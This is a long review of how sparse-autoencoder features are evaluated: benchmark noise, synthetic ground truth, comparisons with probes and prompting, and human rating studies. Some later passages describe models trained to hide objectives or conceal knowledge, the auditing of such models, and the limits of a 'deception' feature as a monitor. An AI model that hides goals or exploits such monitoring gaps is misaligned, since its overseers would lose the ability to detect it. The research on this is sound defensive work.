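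The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the SCR advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly. The advantage also depends on SCR and TPP measuring what their names suggest.

### Running the same test five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests: sparse probing, a later version called sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and sets its regularisation strength by cross-validation.

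The audit began with one Gemma Scope SAE that has 65,000 features. Chanin ran every test on it five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any difference between a test's five scores was noise.

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
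| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 times that of one score. Because five runs give only a rough estimate s of that standard deviation, Chanin used the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose cutoff is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

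minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For automated interpretability, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016, so scores of 0.85 and 0.84 are not enough to show that one SAE is better than another. For TPP with 20 ablated features, the number used for SAEBench's main results, the mean was 0.045 and the standard deviation 0.016. The minimum reliable difference is about 0.063, which is larger than the mean score.

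Small figures in this table can hide larger variation. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average, the overall score, had a standard deviation of only 0.001. This is possible only if the two scores move in opposite directions from run to run, so the balance between changing one fact and preserving others is much less stable than the overall score. The automated interpretability score is steady because it averages over 1,000 features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual features can still change rank from one draw of passages to another.

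### Watching scores during training

Running a test twice on one SAE can't show whether the test distinguishes between SAEs. Chanin therefore trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score improved. With 500 ablated features, SCR and TPP declined for all four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their rankings become unreliable at 500, but SCR also declined with only 10 ablated features for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, the trend was a drop of about 0.09 over the run, three times the minimum reliable difference.

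Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty. That assumes training makes a dictionary better at separating concepts, but the pressure for sparsity also causes absorption, so some kinds of separation might really get worse.

A second experiment compared SAEs that were much more alike, as researchers usually do when they tune a design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, with three seeds per version, and split the variation in each metric into three parts:

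share due to version = V_version / (V_version + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

V_version is the variance between the versions' average scores, V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same version, and V_checkpoint is the variance between points in one training run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20: three measures of reconstruction, the share of features that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL's overall score. Automated interpretability reached 0.16, which is weak evidence of a real difference, and SCR with 10 features reached 0.09.

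The metrics' rankings also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. For nine metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner, but with four versions and three seeds, a metric that ranked the versions at random would do this about 38% of the time.

A metric can be sound and still show no difference between SAEs. The four versions differed in reconstruction, but they may have been equally good at separating concepts, in which case even a perfect metric would give them the same score. Testing whether a metric gives better SAEs higher scores requires SAEs whose quality is known.

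### Artificial activations with known features

*SynthSAEBench* supplies such SAEs by replacing the language model with a random generator. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of directions from a fixed list of 16,384 features, about 34 at a time:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is absent) and b is a constant offset. A few features are common and most are rare. Of the total, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can fire only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The remaining features stand outside the trees, and weak random correlations link some features' firings.

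The benchmark's two main scores are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and F1. MCC, used earlier to compare two training runs, here compares the SAE's directions with the true ones. F1 measures how well each SAE feature detects the true feature closest to it. An SAE whose directions are accurate but whose features fire too often can have a high MCC and a low F1.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because SAEs on real models are probably also smaller than the true list of features. Matryoshka SAEs again did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, which supports the SAEBench result without relying on SCR or TPP. Their best F1 was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each probe's cutoff was tuned for F1, while an SAE feature counted as firing at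 any value above zero.

Comparing SAEs against known features also revealed a failure that measuring reconstruction alone would have missed. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. They had learned to use the overlap between features instead of finding the features themselves. When the generator packed the same features into fewer dimensions, increasing their overlap, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their other scores fell.

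*SynthSAEBench* is intended as a lower-bound test, on the reasoning that a design that fails when every activation really is a sparse sum of directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a reasonable way to reject designs, but it assumes that real activations are at least as difficult in every relevant way. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how they are correlated. In the benchmark, the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, roughly what a billion random directions would have in a model the width of Gemma 2 2B. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, the average would be below 0.1 even with ten trillion random directions, so large models could be easier in this respect.

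An SAE's failures on synthetic data are more likely to carry over to a real model than its successes. An SAE that recovers fixed linear directions may still do badly on a model that represents some concepts in another form, and the data generator can't include complications that its designers haven't thought of.

### A perfect dictionary that loses

Chanin used this generator to evaluate the tests themselves. The audit compared 35 trained SAEs, from five designs at seven levels of sparsity, with a perfect dictionary made of the 4,096 most common true features and their exact strengths. It scored all of them on artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It could not include automated interpretability, which needs text, or RAVEL, which needs a language model.

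The table shows the rank correlation between each test and MCC across the trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 features for probing and 10, 100 and 500 for the other tests.

| Test | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
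| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features outside the dictionary | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

TPP scores tracked SAE quality more closely on features that the SAEs were too small to include than on those they should have learned. With 10 ablated features, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. The fixed number of ablations may be partly responsible. Ablating one or two features of a perfect dictionary is enough to remove the unwanted cue, but the test ablates eight or nine others as well. Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

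Sparse probing performed best, but its scores saturate. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single true features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a poor dictionary but can't rank good ones.

Chanin also damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions, so each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights but kept the original L0.

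| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on when features fire, so they can't detect a decoder that is completely wrong. Their chance-level scores are also high. Ten of the 14 passages that SAEBench's judge sees are random. If the feature doesn't fire on any of those ten, a judge that always answers no is right on 10 of 14, or 71%, so a judge could match the random SAE's 0.694 without knowing anything about the feature.

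Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. But SCR did detect both kinds of damage in the damaged SAEs, so it can still help identify a badly flawed dictionary, though it shouldn't be used to choose between two working ones. Matryoshka SAEs keep their advantage without either test, since they also led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the artificial data.

The audit has limits of its own:

- The training experiments used one language model, and the comparison of different designs had one training seed per SAE.
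- Three seeds per version are the minimum for splitting the variance, so the individual shares are imprecise, and 300 million tokens may not have been enough for training to settle.
- The test of validity rests on one artificial generator, which Chanin helped to design. On three variants of it, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each of those figures comes from five SAEs and one seed.
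- A test passed if it followed either MCC or F1. Sparse probing with 16 features had a correlation of −0.22 with F1 on single true features, so a stricter rule would have failed it.
- Absorption and unlearning were outside the audit.

### Board games and tasks with known solutions

Models that learn a small world with known rules fall between artificial data and ordinary language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. Both models learned only from lists of moves, yet the chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations.

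The researchers can compute the true board at every move, which gives them 768 yes-or-no properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. They added strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. Their coverage score finds the best detector of each property and averages the results:

coverage = average over properties g of the highest F1(feature i at threshold t, property g)

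where the maximum runs over all features and ten thresholds. If the best features for three properties have F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, coverage is 0.6. Board reconstruction instead allows several features to share a property. It uses 1,000 games to find features that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire for a property. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that the property holds whenever any of those features fires, and computes F1 for the whole board. A feature for a common arrangement of several pieces does badly on coverage, because it misses most boards on which any one of those pieces is present, but it can contribute to the reconstructed board.

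These scores can show that an SAE has found facts that a trained network represents, which scores on artificial activations can't do. But the researchers chose which board properties to score, and they acknowledge that the scores depend on their preconceptions. The network may divide the board into different properties, so an SAE could lose points for finding the ones the network uses.

Game models may also need different dictionaries than language models do. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that features in an Othello model fire much more densely than in language models. In some late layers, the average number firing approached 128, the full width of the model. A dictionary design that works best under those conditions may not work best on text, where most concepts are absent most of the time.

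Supervised dictionaries let researchers evaluate SAEs on a real language model, but only for a task they already understand. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such benchmark, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, for GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this, so Makelov and colleagues could build a dictionary from the relevant properties of the sentence and compare SAEs against it.

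This method can show how close an SAE comes to a supervised dictionary on that task. It provides little evidence about the thousands of features that the task never uses, and the supervised dictionary is only as good as the account of the task used to build it. The method also doesn't scale, since every new task needs its own investigation. SAGE, a later framework by Venhoff and colleagues, automates the search for the relevant parts of the model, but its supervised dictionaries still only approximate the true features.

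### A procedure for building a benchmark

The designers would have found most of the faults in the audit before publication if they had tested the benchmark on dictionaries whose rank they already knew. The following steps include that test.

1. Fix the claim. "This feature fires on most effusions" and "this SAE separates effusions from chest drains better than that one" need different tests. The claim should name the concept, the kind of input, and whether it concerns one feature, a group or a whole dictionary. It also determines which parts of the SAE the test must involve. A claim about steering, for example, can't rest on a test that a shuffled decoder passes.

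2. Include a perfect dictionary and a broken one. Artificial data allow a complete perfect dictionary. On real X-rays, a made-up feature that fires exactly where radiologists marked an effusion can play that role for detection, and a direction learned from labelled examples can set a practical upper limit for interventions. If a trained SAE beats the perfect dictionary, the test is wrong. The broken versions set the floor. On the damaged SAE's scale, where random weights score 0.694 and a perfect score is 1, the original's 0.790 for automated interpretability is less than a third of the way up.

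3. Add negative controls, which are tasks that a good dictionary has no reason to do well on. Shuffling the effusion labels among the X-rays gives one, and concepts too rare for the dictionary to have learned give another. The controls need checking too. In two variants of the artificial data where the supposedly missing features fired more often or varied more in strength, probing scores on them still rose with quality, with correlations of about 0.7, probably because related features inside the dictionary gave them away. Frozen baselines belong at this step as well.

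4. Repeat the seeds, and keep two kinds apart. Rerunning the test on one SAE measures the noise of the test. Retraining the SAE measures how much a design's score depends on luck. A claim that one design is better needs both.

5. Publish the smallest detectable difference next to every score. With S runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives t × s × √(2/S), where t is the cutoff for 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. That is about 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five. (The paper's own text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from the formula.) For sparse probing with one feature, five runs per SAE would lower the detectable difference from 0.035 to 0.013. For comparisons between designs, s has to come from retrained SAEs.

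6. Keep a held-out set, of concepts as well as examples. Designers who tune an SAE on the same 35 probing tasks for long enough will find settings that suit those tasks. The danger exists even within a single evaluation: SAEBench's unlearning score is the best result among 16 combinations of settings, chosen on the same questions that produce the score. Choosing the combination on half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half would remove that bias.

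## Comparing features with simpler methods on practical tasks

Benchmarks such as SAEBench mostly compare SAEs with one another, so the SAE that scores best may still do worse than a method that needs no SAE. If a feature captures a concept that the model uses, it should help someone detect that concept, change the model's output or discover something new. A fair test compares the feature with the best simple method for the same task, which is often a linear probe on the original activations for detection and may just be a prompt for steering.

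### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

A linear probe is hard to beat when labelled examples are plentiful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions that might favour SAEs. When examples are few or unreliable, a probe on raw activations may fit chance patterns in the training data, which a probe limited to a few meaningful features might avoid. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. These tasks later formed the basis of the sae-probes benchmark that Chanin audited.

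The SAE probes work like those in SAEBench's sparse probing test, but with 16 or 128 features. The baselines are logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagine a practitioner who chooses the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then measures its AUC on test data. They do this with and without SAE probes among the options. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe, and the test AUC would be 0.02 lower than with the baseline.

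With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Harder conditions didn't help:

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | up to half of the labels flipped | no meaningful gain |
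| Shifted data | eight tasks with altered test inputs | often worse |

When data is noisy or shifted, the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One shifted task was to recognise the phrase "living room" after translation into French. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on the French test. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The label was accurate for the English text but did not indicate that the feature would miss the French phrase.

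The strength of the baseline also changed the result. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this approach to 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), the team describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months before.

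### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on both detection and steering, using chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write texts that contained them. The supervised methods could learn from 144 examples per concept. The simplest of these, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

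w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The dot product of w with a new activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w steers the model towards it.

To score steering, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the user's instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

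| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same dictionaries, but choosing the feature using examples instead of its label raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the deficit in detection therefore came from the labels, not from a lack of suitable features. Still, counting words did almost as well, which suggests many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

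Using examples to choose the feature did not improve steering. Linear probes were likewise better at detection than steering; they were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because their automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would improve steering. Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their measure of the match is a version of F1 that gives false firings a weight v:

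F1 = 2TP / (2TP + v·FP + FN), where v = (1 − π₀)π / [π₀(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a setting fixed at 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, v is about 10, so a false firing counts about ten times as much as a miss. They chose this weighting partly because users often leave out tags that would fit, so a firing on an untagged post may be correct. The high weight favours features that rarely fire on these doubtful cases. They dropped rare tags and features with little measured influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

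On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Leaving out the filter that selected features for their influence on the output made only a modest difference. A close match with human tags therefore predicted a feature's steering effect fairly well, whereas the MAIRA-2 study found only a weak link between labels and steering effects.

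However, AxBench sampled its concepts from a published list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only those for which the dictionary had a good match. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The result is good evidence that poor labels had hidden some useful features, but weaker evidence that SAEs can match fine-tuning on concepts chosen without regard to the dictionary.

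The judge's ratings may also be unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some replies that plainly contained the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the replies more generously than the judge did, without a clear bias for or against any method.

### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on the safety task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test set had not appeared in training. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only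 asked the model to list synonyms for words in a dangerous request.

A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team had expected a probe on a few features to cope better with the new prompts, because it would have less room to pick up irrelevant patterns.

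A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information, as in the neutrino study.

The SAE did help in one way, by revealing irrelevant formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

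The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Besides its own experiment, it cited the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, disappointing attempts to remove knowledge from models, and known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. Smith and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and don't say that others should stop working on them.

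### What losing and winning can show

In a discussion of the DeepMind report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this kind of comparison. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE has found the right concepts.

A linear probe has advantages unrelated to how the model organises its knowledge. It is trained on examples of the exact concept being tested, while an SAE feature is learned without them. It can also combine many weak cues, including some that the SAE leaves out. Suppose an X-ray model has a single category for any fluid in the chest, inside or outside the lung. A feature for that category would describe the model correctly but detect pleural effusions less accurately than a probe trained on them. For this reason, another participant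 in the discussion suggested testing whether features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of whether the request meets a human definition of harm.

This justifies using the feature as a description but not as a detector. A hospital or developer trying to detect something specific needs a different method if the feature misses it, whatever the reason.

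Even when a feature beats simpler methods, the result doesn't validate its label, because an ordinary probing test never uses the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

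A test can support a label only if the label affects the result. In AxBench, the label determined which feature to use, so the score of 0.695 is better evidence about the labels than the 0.917. Labels can also be used to decide which features a probe may keep. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels sounded on three of their shifted tasks. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

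Marks considers this kind of selection a fairer test of interpretability. His team had used it to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of professions, and SAEBench's SCR test is based on this idea. Even on this task, the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well.

### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In all of these tasks, the researcher names the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. They describe a method with three steps:

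1. Train an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome, here the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label those features, and treat each label as a hypothesis.

An SAE-based method for generating hypotheses produced more statistically significant ones than prompting a language model, topic modelling (which groups words that tend to occur together) or the same method without the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. In another application, the method revealed that the human ratings used to train chatbots often favoured toxic replies.

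Unreliable features can still be useful for discovery because they only need to suggest an idea. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" fires on half of the surprising headlines. A researcher can still annotate every headline for surprise and test whether surprise is linked to clicks, without using the feature again. In detection or steering, these misses would directly harm the result.

The later check can reject false hypotheses, but it can't find ones that were never proposed. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, that concept never becomes a hypothesis, and a second training run might have suggested other hypotheses. A confirmed hypothesis is evidence about headlines, but it doesn't show whether the feature matches its label.

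Researchers should compare SAEs with baselines on discovery tasks as well as detection tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models, voting by majority, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Logistic regression also pointed to the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't necessary for the discovery. But the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the regression on the sentences with wrong labels.

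Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will also become competitive on known concepts. They acknowledge the view that the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts.

### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can test discovery more strictly by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking investigators to find it. Marks's team ran such an audit, and he later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline. Investigators could search the training data for clues without looking inside the model, so an SAE's success at the same task is less impressive than it seems.

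*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses models that hold information but conceal it. One refuses to reveal the user's gender, though its internal activations carry strong signals during the refusal that the user is female. The study compares SAEs with other ways of reading activations and with methods that use only prompts and replies. It tunes both the activation-based and the prompt-based methods on separate validation data so that neither group benefits from better settings.

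*AuditBench* (2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The auditors are AI agents with different tools. The best tools overall used only prompts and replies, and ran inside a program that structured how the agent used them. Tools that read the model's activations helped on some of the models. Raw SAE output was too long and noisy for the agents to use until the researchers developed several stages of filtering. A successful audit with such a tool therefore tests the SAE and its filters together. Running the same filters on features from a random baseline would help separate the SAE's contribution from that of the filters.

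Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* cites evidence that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that arises gradually during training may be more diffuse. How hard a behaviour was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it.

These audits help show how far a safety claim can rely on a feature. If a feature labelled "deception" fires during a test, auditors have a lead they can check against the model's behavior. If it does not fire, that is much weaker evidence, because the feature may miss some forms of deception, just as the "living room" feature missed French. To be reassured by that result, a developer would need to know how often the feature fires on models known to deceive, and whether a linear probe or a few well-chosen prompts would catch more of them.

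## Studies in which people judge features

Language models wrote and scored most of the labels described so far, but the labels are meant for people. Studies with human raters can test whether people can use a label to predict how a feature behaves, and whether a language-model judge is a fair substitute for a human one.

### Four tasks

Human raters can do four kinds of task:

| Task | What the person does | Score from guessing |
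|---|---|---|
| Coherence rating | rates whether a feature's examples share one concept | none |
| Labelling | writes down the concept that the examples share | none |
| Odd one out | finds the one example on which the feature is silent | 1 in 5, with five examples |
| Prediction | decides whether the feature fires on a new input | 1 in 2, with as many firing as silent inputs |

Coherence ratings and written labels have no right answer to check them against. A rater shown the four tennis scenes from the earlier example will find them coherent and will probably accept "sports ball" as a plausible label. Finding the odd one out has a right answer, but a rater can spot a beach among four tennis scenes without knowing whether the feature responds to the ball, the racket or the court. In a prediction task, the rater applies the label to a new image. Given a photograph of a football, a rater using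 the label "sports ball" will predict that the feature fires, which is wrong if the feature responds only to tennis.

Before SAEs became popular, vision researchers used prediction tasks to test feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to make a neuron fire strongly. Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people either these images or natural photographs that activate the neuron strongly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People answered more accurately with the natural photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to compare nine vision models and found that larger models were no easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a classifier's answers instead of a neuron's firing. Kim and colleagues (2022) designed the HIVE framework to test explanations in settings closer to real decisions, and found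 that explanations led people to trust a classifier even when it was wrong.

The benchmark in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps the two-image format but replaces the person with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The model predicts which of two images activates a feature more, with five pairs for each of 1,000 features. The researchers drew these features at random after removing those that fire very often, almost never or mainly on backgrounds, so the scores don't describe the whole dictionary.

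### What the strongest examples hide

Raters usually see only the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly, which can make the feature look far more consistent than it is, as with feature A and its striped bellies. Showing them weaker firings as well corrects this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives its label writer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range of firing strengths. *From Activation to Intervention* compares explanations made up of only the images that activate the feature most strongly with explanations that also include images on which its activation is lowest. In both papers a language model reads the examples, but the same selection would work for people.

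The format of the examples also affects the ratings, and a poor display can cause a low rating. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of three vision models. Features in the early layers often fire on a single patch, so they looked meaningless in displays of whole images. When the researchers also showed the individual patches, many of these features were easy to interpret.

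### Choosing features, comparisons and raters

The same vision study shows how to choose features fairly. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 displays at random from SAE features and individual neurons and mixed them together. They rated each display as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing which kind it was. Because their familiarity with the field might have biased them, they also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours on the task. Both groups rated SAE features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

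In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3 Sonnet. They inspected random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Neurons are an easy baseline to beat, however. Features from an SAE trained on a random network can also have accurate labels, so a stricter study would include some of those and hide their origin too. The students' ratings measure only how coherent the displays look. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features represented things like the narrow space between two objects. Such a feature may be consistent but harder to recognise than one for dogs.

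In prediction tasks, researchers need to choose the inputs that don't make a feature fire as carefully as the features themselves, because random ones rarely reveal that a label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write labels, made the task harder by using pairs of texts with similar meanings. Three annotators read a label and two such texts, and chose the one more likely to make the feature fire. They did not know which method had written the label, and the features and texts were in random order. On average, they chose correctly for 43.67 of 50 features with the paper's own labels and 31.67 with labels from a method called Activation Oracles, while guessing would give 25. The test can therefore separate good labels from poor ones, but because the annotators had to choose one text, it doesn't measure how often they would have expected the feature to fire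 on both.

Raters also need practice on features outside the study, and enough knowledge to understand the inputs. A student can judge a label about round shapes, but a label about retinoid drugs may need a clinician. The raters are often the researchers themselves. In Tian and colleagues' sensitivity study, for example, one author helped annotate the data. Blinding is more important in such cases, because researchers know which result they hope for. Researchers should also set the rules for excluding raters beforehand, or they may drop the people who found the features hardest to understand.

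### Enough features as well as enough people

A study with many raters can still say little about a dictionary if it covers few features. Suppose P people judge the same F features, with one question per feature. The variance of their average accuracy is

V = σ_F² / F + σ_P² / P + σ_R² / (F × P)

Here σ_F² measures how much features differ in difficulty, σ_P² how much people differ in skill, and σ_R² the remaining variation in a single answer. The square root of V is the standard error. With invented but reasonable values of 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.16, it works out as follows:

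| Features | People | Answers | Standard error | If all answers counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 42 | 0.155 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 4,200 | 0.142 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.052 | 0.037 |

The first row has the same numbers of features and initial participants as the image-patch study by Chiaburu and colleagues, in which people spent 25 minutes on average on just two features. Recruiting a hundred times as many people would barely reduce the error, because the result would still depend on which two features the researchers picked. A study with three people and 50 features, the size of the *SAEExplainer* study, would have a much smaller error.

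The last column gives the error calculated when the analysis ignores this structure. With 4,200 answers about two features, the error would appear to be 0.007 when it is really 0.142. A mixed-effects model avoids this mistake by giving each person and each feature its own offset and estimating from the data how much the offsets vary. When raters' time is limited, asking a few questions about many features is usually better, and different people can judge different sets of features as long as the sets overlap.

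### Measuring agreement

If two raters disagree about a feature, at least one of them is a poor guide to it, or the question is too vague. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but two raters who say yes to nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

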